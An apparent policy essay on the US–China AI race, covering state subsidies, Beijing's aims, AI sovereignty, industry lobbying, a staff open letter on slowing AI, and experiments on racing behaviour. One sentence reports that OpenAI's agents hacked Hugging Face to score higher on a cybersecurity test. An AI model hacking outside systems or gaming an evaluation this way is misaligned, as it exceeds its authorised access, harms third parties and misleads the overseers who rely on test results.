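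Local governments also subsidise computing. Several cities, including Shanghai, give small companies vouchers that cover part of their computing bills. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. This discount supports chipmakers as much as AI developers, because developers have to accept slower chips to get it.

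Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai, took public money earlier than DeepSeek did. It was spun off from Tsinghua, a state university, and in March 2025 investors owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put in about 1.8 billion yuan ($250 million). It has since listed in Hong Kong, and in June 2026 its market value was $95 billion, compared with DeepSeek's valuation of $59 billion at the time. Both companies have built models near the front of the Chinese field, and DeepSeek did so without early state investment, so a developer evidently doesn't need a state shareholder to get there. The $250 million may still have mattered more to Zhipu than billions did to DeepSeek, because Zhipu had fewer other sources of funding when it came.

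The government's main AI programme, AI Plus, promotes the use of AI in manufacturing, health care, education, science and public services. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the programme's targets at 70% uptake of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A company could help meet both targets with models well behind the frontier.

### What Beijing wants

Chan cites this programme as evidence that China and the United States are not running the same race. He says Chinese companies compete to make models efficient, get people to adopt them and build them into cars, phones and robots. He testified to Congress that the goal of Chinese policymakers is "not to achieve AGI" but to improve a wide range of industries. If he is right, that supports the charge that Americans invented the race.

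A shortage of computing power could also explain much of this behaviour, as Chan acknowledges. The United States has about seven times as much as China. Chinese companies with so little would work hard on efficiency whatever they or their government wanted, so their efficiency is weak evidence of anyone's goals.

Beijing's limits on Nvidia chips are better evidence because they worsen Chinese developers' shortage of computing power. The limits are meant to support domestic chipmakers, which have gained from them and from American export controls. Domestic chipmakers had nearly 41% of the Chinese market for AI chips in 2025, while Nvidia alone had 90% or more before 2023. But Wang expects them to need at least another decade to come close to the best American products. A government that thought AGI was two or three years away, and that the first country to build it would dominate the world,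 would hardly restrict its developers' computing power to help its chipmakers. A government that expected a long contest might, so the limits are stronger evidence that Beijing sees no urgency than that it lacks ambition.

China's support for open models also fits badly with a race to AGI, because a company that publishes a model gives it to its rivals too. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) identifies three reasons for this support in Chinese policy documents: to attract developers and companies to Chinese technology, to influence technical standards, and to depend less on foreign suppliers. President Xi publicly called for open-source development in July 2026.

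Jin and colleagues also studied how programmers reacted to American restrictions. They counted forks, which are copies that a programmer makes of a shared project to change it. Around major US policy events, forks of Chinese language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week, or about one extra copy of each project every seven weeks. For American projects, the rise was 0.012. The difference was largest when Washington restricted access to chips. This pattern is consistent with developers turning to open models because they fear losing access to foreign technology, but it is a correlation, and other events in the same weeks, such as the release of a popular model, could explain some of it.

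However, openness can help a country that wants to lead. *Two Loops* (USCC, 2026), from a US congressional commission on China, describes open models as an alternative route to AI leadership. Developers have already made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, and widespread use in factories could give Chinese companies data that their American rivals lack. Free models also take customers from American companies, which need the revenue to pay for their data centres. A government concerned only with relative advantage might support open models for that reason, at least while its own companies are behind.

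Some of China's leading developers are openly trying to build AGI. According to a source quoted by Jiang, Liang told investors in May 2026 that DeepSeek wanted to do anything that made its models more intelligent, and nothing else. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that AGI was only the starting point and that the goal was superintelligence. These two companies are among the most capable in China, so it is not very reassuring that most others say little about AGI.

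Officials' statements are more ambiguous. In 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policymaking body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a term that can mean either AGI or merely general-purpose AI. State investors have since bought stakes in DeepSeek knowing what Liang intends to do with the money. This suggests that Beijing accepts his aim, though the investors may only have expected a good return.

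Fear of American AI may push Beijing further in this direction. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Claude and GPT as examples of systems that could help attackers find and exploit weaknesses in software. If Chinese leaders come to see American models as a security threat, they will expect to lose more by staying behind, whatever they think about AGI. Chan had written in March that China was playing a different game. After the release of Kimi K3, he described AI as "a contest between nations over global power and influence" in *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*. The two views are compatible if China seeks that power mainly through widespread use of its technology.

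On balance, the evidence that China is pursuing adoption and self-reliance is stronger than the evidence for a state-led sprint to AGI. Under the RAND model, that would make China less willing to take risks. If Beijing thinks most of the benefit comes from using AI, and so values coming first at only 5 instead of the 10 in the earlier example, the highest shared cost at which it would accelerate past a cautious rival falls from 1.2 to 0.2. But a race could still occur without the Chinese state wanting AGI, as long as it lets companies such as DeepSeek pursue it, which it has so far.

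A strategy of adoption also has dangers. Once thousands of people have downloaded an open model, no one can recall it if it turns out to be harmful, whereas a developer can withdraw a closed one. Chan's testimony cites CAISI's finding that Chinese models are easier than American ones to trick into ignoring their safety rules. These dangers are closer to the recoverable accidents discussed earlier than to losing a race for superintelligence, though a model that helped someone make a biological weapon could do far more harm.

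### States that cannot come first

No other country has much chance of overtaking both the United States and China, yet many governments pay for AI of their own. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) compares AI to air power. A country that buys its fighter jets abroad can have a strong air force, but its supplier can stop delivering parts. Clancy and Naugle define AI sovereignty as how far a nation controls its AI independently, and propose measuring it by the share of its computing power and frontier models that it supplies itself. Their model describes which resources matter, such as chips, electricity, water and skilled workers, but does not estimate how much independence is worth.

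The risk threshold changes for such a state. A contender may avoid the loss R by advancing, but a state that cannot come first suffers R either way. What it gains by advancing is some independence or bargaining power, worth b. In the notation of the first section, advancing is worth (1 − p)(b − R) − pL and holding back is worth −R. It should advance when

p < b/(b + L − R).

With R at 20 and L at 90, as before, and b at 5, the threshold is 5/75, or about 7%, compared with 30% for the contender in the first section. A smaller state therefore has less reason to gamble. It also has fewer opportunities to do so, because a model a year or two behind the frontier is unlikely to cause a catastrophe that the leaders' models have not already caused.

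The United Arab Emirates is paying to stay close to the leading AI developers rather than trying to overtake them. In May 2025 it agreed with the United States to build a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI among the users. The local developer is G42, whose chairman is also the country's national security adviser. The state also pays for its own open models, including the Falcon series, and a state-backed fund, MGX, has invested in OpenAI and xAI. Because the Emirates would profit if one of these American companies won the race, it has less to fear from coming second and a reason to hope that they don't slow down.

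Saudi Arabia has a similar plan. Its sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, a company founded in 2025 that builds data centres and Arabic-language models. Both countries have cheap energy and plenty of money but depend on American chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, but it could refuse their next request. By Clancy and Naugle's standard, both countries have computing power but little sovereignty. Clancy and Naugle also mention that Iran has targeted data centres with drones, and both countries are within its range.

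France has put more weight on independence. Its main developer, Mistral, raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, mostly from the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, and the French state investment bank also took part. The French armed forces have since agreed to use Mistral's models on infrastructure that France controls. A model somewhat behind the frontier is good enough for this purpose if the alternative is one a foreign government could switch off. Washington's controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, though brief, will have strengthened France's case for independence.

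### Britain and the Manchester Compact

Britain has a weaker claim to a developer of its own, because Google owns Google DeepMind, the leading AI company in London. But Britain's AI Security Institute tests the most capable models from American and Chinese companies. This gives Britain some bargaining power without a frontier model, since few other governments can check developers' claims about their systems.

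On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) set out plans for a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will seek support for the compact in 2027, when it leads the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States, China, France and Saudi Arabia.

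A country in Britain's position has a strong interest in restraint by others. It would suffer from a global catastrophe like everyone else, but it has almost no chance of gaining the advantage that makes the risk worthwhile for a leader. In the example above, its payoff from a catastrophe is 70 lower than its payoff from another country's safe lead. An agreement would therefore be worth 0.7 to it for each percentage point cut from the leaders' risk, and a cut of about seven points would be worth as much as its own AI programme.

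The leaders decide, and Britain has little to offer them. A promise to share test results or coordinate inspections might help two rivals that already wanted an agreement but did not trust each other, though it would do little for a government that preferred to race. Neither the White House accord nor the compact's announced themes include a limit on the speed of development.

Britain has not legislated first either. A parliamentary committee called for an AI law in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British bill, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026). Waiting protects British companies from rules that their competitors escape. It also means Britain will ask Washington and Beijing to accept independent checks that no dedicated British law yet requires.

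## The national-security argument in speeches, filings and policy

American officials and executives often answer calls for caution by pointing to China. Their full argument has four premises: AI will determine which countries are powerful; a country that takes the lead will be hard to catch; China will keep developing AI whatever the United States does; and a Chinese victory would be worse than an American victory that carried a higher risk of catastrophe. Anyone who accepts all four should want the United States to hurry, however dangerous they think the technology is.

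### The case for racing

President Trump stated the first premise in September 2026, when he proclaimed, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues report. Leading Democrats agree. Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, has said that losing ground to China in AI would make the United States "fall behind everywhere". Law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote this and many similar statements in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, though they reject the argument.

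The second premise owes much to "Situational Awareness", a 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner described AI as a decisive strategic technology, called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy, and wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a May 2026 account of the technology industry's lobbying. People who expect a lead to last usually cite recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research and so widens any existing gap.

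Dario Amodei of Anthropic stated the third premise to Congress in 2023, when he said that a pause in American development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes the remark. In July 2026, the economist Christian Catalini asked, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?"

On the fourth premise, Vice President Vance has warned that Americans who paused for safety could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has argued that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". Hegseth was talking about military systems, so he may have had faulty weapons in mind, a risk that is much easier to justify than extinction.

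The national-security argument is strongest when a lead also improves safety. In the Armstrong model, a team that is well ahead can take more precautions without losing its lead. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei proposed that a group of allied countries build AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. The allies would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the economic benefits in return for becoming democratic.

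Many people who talk about a race hold only some of these premises. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, when he was the White House's AI czar, said that winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". By that definition, coming second is expensive but reversible, because a country can win back lost customers. The prospect of losing them is a poor reason to accept a higher risk of catastrophe, though it may be a good reason to promote exports.

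Doubts about the premises compound. Suppose the developer from the first section, which gains 10 from success and loses 90 in a catastrophe, would lose 80 if China became permanently dominant. Holding back leads to that loss only if AI determines national power, the lead lasts and China does not stop. The table shows how the risk threshold depends on the probability the developer assigns to each claim, assuming the claims are independent.

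| Probability of each claim | Expected loss from holding back (R) | Risk threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80 | 90% |
| 80% | 41 | 51% |
| 50% | 10 | 20% |

Someone who is fairly confident of every claim should therefore accept much less risk than someone who is certain. But even a developer who gives each claim a 50% chance of being true has twice the 10% threshold of a developer with no rival. If one claim being true makes the others more likely, the thresholds in the lower two rows should be higher.

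### Company filings and Senate hearings

In early 2025 the US government asked for advice on what became the AI Action Plan. Abiri, a law professor, quotes the replies of several companies. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and said that a patchwork of state laws could undermine American leadership. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic wanted the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment and warned that an energy shortage could drive developers abroad. But Anthropic also used national security to argue for more oversight, asking that federal agencies be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly.

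Abiri calls the prevailing view the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that every extra month of speed does more for national security than any safety gained through oversight. This view assumes that a lead in AI lasts, that rules slow developers down considerably, and that speed without rules makes a country safer. Abiri disputes the second assumption, citing companies that say good rules streamline their work and research finding that environmental regulation has generally had small effects on competitiveness. This evidence applies best to rules that companies can follow while they keep working, and much less to a pause, which is meant to slow them down.

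The distinction matters because politicians and lobbyists use the same argument against both. If the American lead is about seven months, a two-week safety test before each major release would use up about 7% of it, assuming only one release in that period and no other work during the test. Someone who accepts the whole case for racing could therefore still support the test.

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examined six hearings on AI that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours of testimony. Leach grouped statements into themes and looked for beliefs that industry witnesses expressed and senators repeated. The three that stood out were that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American AI serves American values. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause in AI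 development, "I don't think it's going to happen." Senator Chris Coons contrasted AI that strengthens democracy with Chinese AI that reinforces the values of the Communist Party.

Leach finds a contradiction in the industry's claims that AI is unstoppable and yet so fragile that regulation could stunt it. The China argument can reconcile the two, since Congress might be unable to stop AI but still affect which country builds it first. This may be part of why the argument appeals to companies that want few rules.

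Leach illustrates each of these themes with representative quotations but does not count how often they appear, so the study is better evidence that they were present than of how common they were. The choice of witnesses also shaped the record. Leach classes ten of 16 participants as industry representatives, though the paper elsewhere puts the number of witnesses at 21.

### Lobbying

Transformer traces how companies have used the argument. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would leave the country behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, on the grounds that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In its comments on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times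 and tied the rivalry to every proposal, including looser copyright restrictions on training data.

Companies also cite the race with China to support opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on selling chips to China. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls such controls misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. A government therefore cannot derive a policy from the goal of "beating China" until someone specifies what winning means.

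Transformer acknowledges that some advocates sincerely believe the argument. It also discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has financed two of the research organisations that appear to have shaped Biden's policy. The article draws on a forthcoming paper by its author and several critics of the race narrative, so it is better evidence of what companies said and paid for than of how much effect either had.

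### Reasons given and reasons that move people

A filing contains the reasons a company chose to give a particular reader. In 2025 that reader was an administration that had already made AI "dominance" its goal. A company that truly feared Chinese AI and one that only wanted fewer rules would both have mentioned China and written much the same filing, so the filing is little help in telling them apart.

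Private remarks are somewhat better evidence. Transformer, citing *The New Yorker*, recounts that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that OpenAI needed billions from the government because China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". That is one official's judgement of one company almost a decade ago. In January 2025 Axios reporters wrote that senior Biden officials had told them privately that every move was calculated to keep China from winning. These officials had less reason to perform than in a public speech, but they knew they were talking to journalists.

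Positions that go against their holders' interests would be better evidence of sincerity. Nvidia's and Anthropic's views on chip controls both suit their businesses, since Nvidia wants customers and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. He would profit from the expansion he recommended, but a sincere believer might also invest in his own forecast.

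An executive can sincerely believe the national-security argument about China and still build models at the speed that investors and competitors demand. To show that the argument changed a decision, a researcher would need to know what the executive would have done without it, and speeches don't provide that information.

### A race without a finish line

Arbel and Tokson dispute the premise that a lead in AI will last. They argue that military and commercial AI will keep improving with no fixed end, unlike the race to the Moon, which ended when someone got there. Competitors can also learn from the leader's work. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. Competitors could still see from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Anthropic has said that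 three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

If this is right, a government that speeds up because it fears a Chinese system may cause that system to be built sooner, and China's progress will then seem to confirm the fear.

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, so the American lead has been short but persistent. A lead of a few months gives a country lasting dominance only if those months are decisive. A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, doubts that they would be and expects Chinese developers to follow closely, much as other countries followed the United States in building nuclear weapons.

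Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that recursive self-improvement is the best reason to think the race has a finish line. They expect returns to diminish and progress to run into shortages of chips, factories and electricity, which would give the follower time to catch up. But they concede that the strategic advantages of superintelligence are "potentially enormous", and they object to racing for it mainly because nobody yet knows how to make it safe. The lack of a finish line is therefore a good objection to racing for ordinary AI, but the dispute about superintelligence depends much more on the probability of catastrophe.

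Even a temporary lead can matter. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A country with such a model could repair its own systems and break into a rival's before the rival could do the same. The gap in this ability is real regardless of who first described AI as a race, since American and British testers found the Chinese model Kimi K3 well below the frontier at cyberattacks.

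But a decisive advantage would require more, such as the ability to disable a rival's armed forces before the rival could repair its systems or retaliate. Hacking abilities also endanger the country that has them. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July merely to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Better hacking models therefore make falling behind more damaging, but they also increase the harm a developer can do by losing control of them.

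### Who made it a race

In a paper quoted by *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, argues that the story of a race for global dominance began as "a fiction". He and the researcher Kristy Loke contend in The Wire China that the race to AGI is between American companies, which use "the spectre of Chinese AGI" to justify it. They argue that Chinese leaders care more about economic development and have not made AGI a national target.

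Americans did much to spread the national-security argument. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, cited China's plans and progress in calling for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending. People also moved between government and industry, including Tarun Chhabra, a technology adviser in the Biden White House who later became Anthropic's head of national security. He submitted testimony to the Senate titled *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025).

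Transformer dates American fears about Chinese AI to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That is far less than a plan to reach AGI first, but a government could reasonably take notice of it. The people who say China is racing will profit from the claim, but that does not make it false. It has to be judged on evidence from China, which so far points more to adoption and self-reliance than to a state-led race.

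The more serious charge is that the national-security argument could cause the race it describes. Arbel and Tokson describe a security dilemma, in which each country's defensive investment looks aggressive to the other and prompts it to invest more. The RAND game shows when this could happen. With a shared cost of 2, each country should stay cautious only if it is at least 60% confident that its rival will too. If speeches about dominance lowered that confidence from 70% to 50% on both sides, both would accelerate, though each would have preferred mutual caution. With a shared cost of 1, each would accelerate whatever it expected of its rival, so the speeches would not affect either country's choice.

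There is little direct evidence that this has happened. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released the Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". Transformer reports that a Chinese participant there said the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Critics would predict this effect, but the report is one person's account, and Chinese officials may have had other reasons to resist guardrails.

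### Charging the catastrophe to the rival

Safety engineers usually start by asking how much harm a society will tolerate from a technology. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) cite Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped build the first atomic bombs and later studied the risks of nuclear power. Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the risks of everyday life. A 1% chance of human extinction spread over ten years would be ten times that limit, since it averages 1,000 deaths a year per million.

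Khlaaf and Myers West regard talk of extinction as speculative and are more worried about unreliable AI in weapons and infrastructure. They object that AI companies and safety organisations now decide how much risk is acceptable, and use an arms race to justify accepting more. Starr thought that in a democracy technical experts should measure risks and let society decide how much to accept.

The national-security argument raises the acceptable risk by changing the alternative to building the system. If the alternative is that nobody builds it, the example developer should accept a 10% risk of catastrophe. It should accept 30% if the alternative is a rival's lead, counted as a loss of 20, and 90% if the alternative is domination, counted as a loss of 80. The system is equally dangerous in all three cases. Another article for the Lowy Institute describes a "suicide region", in which Washington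 and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first. Under the formula, a developer would accept a 50% risk even if it counted a rival's victory as a loss of only 40, less than half the loss from a catastrophe.

The argument can also lead a developer to disregard its own risk by attributing it to a rival. Suppose two governments each believe that their own project has a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that the rival's project would be just as dangerous if they held back. Each can then conclude that going ahead adds no risk, since the world would face the same danger anyway. But if both projects continue and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 44%.

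Comparing a country's own advance with a rival's victory is reasonable if those are the only two possible outcomes. The premise that China will not stop rules out a third outcome, in which neither country builds the dangerous system until both know how to control it. That outcome would require an agreement between them.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter asking Washington to help create a way to slow AI. It had 1,134 signatories at first and later more than 1,300. Earlier open letters had come largely from outside critics, but this one was signed by Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

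The signatories asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They say they fear that AI will soon automate AI research and that its capabilities will then grow too fast for people to understand or control. They also accept part of the case for racing, writing that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. But they suggest that verification might solve the problem of rivals refusing to stop, which advocates of racing treat as a fixed fact.

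*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes estimates that about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed the letter by the evening of its launch. The percentages depend on employee numbers from LinkedIn, and the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior staff, so the figures do not measure opinion within the companies. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, thought the letter understated the risk of extinction. Its mild wording probably helped attract people who disagree about the size of that risk.

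One signatory, the OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could drive governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. People inside the industry are thus making the same point as critics about the fear of losing, even though their employers told the government in 2025 that America must stay ahead. The two positions are compatible, because a company can prefer that there be no race and still want to win if there is one.

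Of the three main objections to the letter, the most important is Catalini's question about why China would wait. The signatories have only a partial answer, because the tools they want do not yet exist. Dean Ball, a signatory from OpenAI, thinks an agreement could start with just the United States and China. Fortune reports that some experts favour a deal like those on nuclear weapons, with verification and limits on both sides. Such a deal would let each government check whether the other had slowed down, instead of assuming that it would not, as advocates of racing do.

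Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the companies "could just stop". OpenAI's two pauses show that a company can stop for a week or two, but a long halt by one developer would leave its competitors free to continue. Other critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that would keep newcomers out. Readers cannot determine the companies' motives from the text of the letter, just as they could not from the 2025 filings.

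Altman said the day after the launch that he had talked with White House officials about the need to slow development. The Trump administration has argued that international governance would hold the United States back against China. Verification could weaken that objection, but an American government would find a slowdown costly even if it knew that China had stopped. Axios estimates that about 40% of the stock market's value now depends on expectations about AI.

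## Experiments, games and surveys on getting ahead of a rival

Models of AI races assume that people take more risks when a rival pulls ahead and that governments mind a rival's gains. Speeches and company filings are a poor test because governments and companies choose what to reveal in them. Experiments, role-playing games and surveys can test these assumptions better, although most participants are online volunteers, students or voters, and very few have run a government or an AI company.

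### A race between two strangers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 338 people online and paired them up. Each player took the role of a company developing a technology and chose safe or unsafe development in every round. A safe round moved the player forward by one step and an unsafe round by one and a half. An unsafe round also earned more points immediately, 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for a safe round. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players didn't know which round would be the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split the prize.

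Unsafe development risked a setback that wiped out everything the player had earned. This risk rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback. Both players could see each other's previous choice, progress and accumulated risk.

The researchers' main predictions, registered in advance, were that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. But players chose unsafe development about equally often at both levels, and a standard test of risk attitudes did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% group later.

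The researchers then searched the data for other patterns, which is useful for finding hypotheses but only weakly tests them. The clearest pattern was that players tended to copy their rival. If a player who had just been safe and was level with the rival would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing unsafe development, that chance was about 65% when the rival had made an unsafe move.

Race position mattered less consistently. After a round in which both players had been safe, each extra step of lead went with a lower chance of an unsafe choice, equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 43%. This result was only just statistically significant by the usual test, and it was no longer significant when the researchers excluded each player's first move. By the same estimates, players who had just been unsafe against a safe rival were slightly more likely to be unsafe again if they were ahead.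 The paper's title therefore claims more than its evidence supports.

The rules of the game help explain these results. The table gives a player's average earnings, calculated from the rules, in a nine-round race where each side makes the same choice every time.

| Player's choice | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 5 |
| Always unsafe, maximum risk 10% | 109 | 61 |
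| Always unsafe, maximum risk 60% | 49 | 27 |
| Always unsafe, maximum risk 90% | 12 | 7 |

Against a rival who is always unsafe, a player earns more by being unsafe too, even at a maximum risk of 90%, so players who copied an unsafe rival may have been maximising their earnings. Against a rival who is always safe, a player can win the whole prize with a single unsafe round. Doing this earns about 103 on average if the maximum risk is 60% and about 99 if it is 90%. The difference is small, so it isn't surprising that both groups behaved alike.

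Losing the race was also nearly as bad as suffering a setback. A player who always played safe and lost to an unsafe rival earned about 5 points, and a player who suffered a setback earned nothing. A winner could earn more than 120. A player who was otherwise sure to lose should therefore have accepted any setback risk below about 96%. By comparison, the developer in the first section, who loses 20 if a rival takes the lead and 90 in a catastrophe, has a risk threshold of 30%. The experiment is a good guide to rivalry between states only if coming second is almost as bad as being destroyed.

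The setback also ruined only the player who had taken the risks. People might take even less care if others bore part of the damage. But a shared catastrophe gives each side a reason to want its rival to be careful. These players had no such reason, and no experiment can put players' own survival at stake.

The players were anonymous, had no shared history, could not negotiate and had no voters or allies to answer to. They could see exactly what their rival was doing, which governments usually can't. Because every player faced a rival, the experiment does not show how people would have behaved without one. It weakly supports the prediction that a state takes more risks when it falls behind, and offers somewhat better support for the idea that recklessness spreads by imitation.

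### Minding a rival's gains

No one has run an experiment that measures the relative-concern weight, ψ, for AI. The closest evidence comes from international trade, where political scientists have asked whether people care how much a foreign country gains.

Mutz and Kim, in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, retell an Eastern European folk tale about a peasant called Vladimir. God offers Vladimir any wish, on condition that his neighbour Ivan gets twice as much, and Vladimir asks God to take out one of his eyes. Ivan would then lose both of his, so the wish makes sense if Vladimir values a loss to Ivan more than half as much as an equal gain to himself.

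To find out whether Americans think this way, Mutz and Kim ran an experiment in December 2013 with 2,350 people from a nationally representative panel. Each read about a trade policy with one of three effects: the United States gained jobs and its partner lost them, the reverse, or both gained. Support was 69% higher when the United States gained jobs than when it lost them. But when the United States gained, whether the partner gained or lost jobs made no difference on average. Support on a four-point scale was 2.78 in one case and 2.74 in the other.

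That average combines two groups with opposite preferences. People who scored low on social dominance orientation, a measure of how much someone prefers hierarchy to equality, liked the policy better when both countries gained, while high scorers liked it better when the partner lost. Half the sample had said months earlier that trade helps one country at the other's expense, and they also liked the policy better when the partner lost. Participants also thought that the United States had gained more when the partner lost jobs, although the stated American gain was the same. Some people who seem to care about relative advantage may therefore be misjudging the absolute gain.

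A later experiment separated two motives that Mutz and Kim's comparison had mixed. A trading partner's job losses improve America's relative position but also hurt foreign workers, and the two effects could cancel out. In August 2018, during the trade war between the United States and China, researchers asked 1,733 Americans on the website Mechanical Turk about a proposal to remove or impose limits on imports. Removing the limits would benefit both countries' citizens, while imposing them would benefit Americans and harm the foreigners. Some participants also learned that the foreigners would be affected much more than Americans. The table shows how this information changed their support, on a scale from 0 to 6.

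| Policy | Extra information | Partner is China | Partner is unnamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries gain | The partner gains much more | −0.71 | −0.29 |
| Americans gain, the partner loses | The partner's loss is much larger than the American gain | −0.57 | −0.80 |

All of these changes except the −0.29 were statistically significant. People wanted to gain more than their partner when both gained, especially if the partner was China. But they did not want to win by inflicting heavy losses, even on China during a trade war. People who had learned that China's losses would be larger were 16 percentage points more likely to mention concern for others when explaining their answers.

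A single ψ cannot describe these answers. In the formula that subtracts ψ times the rival's payoff, a larger Chinese loss should raise support whenever ψ is above zero, but support fell. The results better fit the narrower reading, in which ψ covers only power. However, the participants judged the welfare of ordinary citizens, with no mention of weapons. They might feel differently about damage to an enemy's missile forces, and officials might feel differently from the participants.

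### Arms-race messages

If people's concern about a rival depends on what they read, leaders might be able to raise or lower it. Zhang and Dafoe tested this with messages about AI in a survey they published in 2019, which GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes. All participants read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read a short news article with one of three messages: that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead, quoting a security official; that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, quoting Elon Musk; or the same warning with an appeal to common humanity, quoting Stephen Hawking.

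Participants then considered two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some of its advantages. On average, Americans weakly agreed with both, and agreement with one was almost unrelated to agreement with the other.

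Only the Musk article had a clear effect, lowering agreement with the first statement by 27%. The call to stay ahead changed little, perhaps because all participants had already read that a race was under way. Hawking's warning about the same war also changed little, so the Musk result may be partly due to the speaker, or to chance. The experiment does not support the idea that a short nationalist message makes people keener to race. It cannot rule out that years of such messages do, and most Americans have heard them by now. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 85% said countries were already competing for the most advanced AI.

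### Role-playing governments

Role-playing games imitate government decisions better than experiments that offer a choice between two buttons, because governments decide in groups, over years, and with many options. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* draws on 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play the United States, China and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which covers about two years, a team takes up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among projects that advance AI or make it safer. Teams may keep their moves secret. If a team builds AI powerful enough to transform society as much as farming or the steam engine did, a dice roll determines whether the system is safe.

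Most sessions had 8 to 12 players. At least 39 of the 43 sessions included people who worked in, or were training for, AI development or governance. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common.

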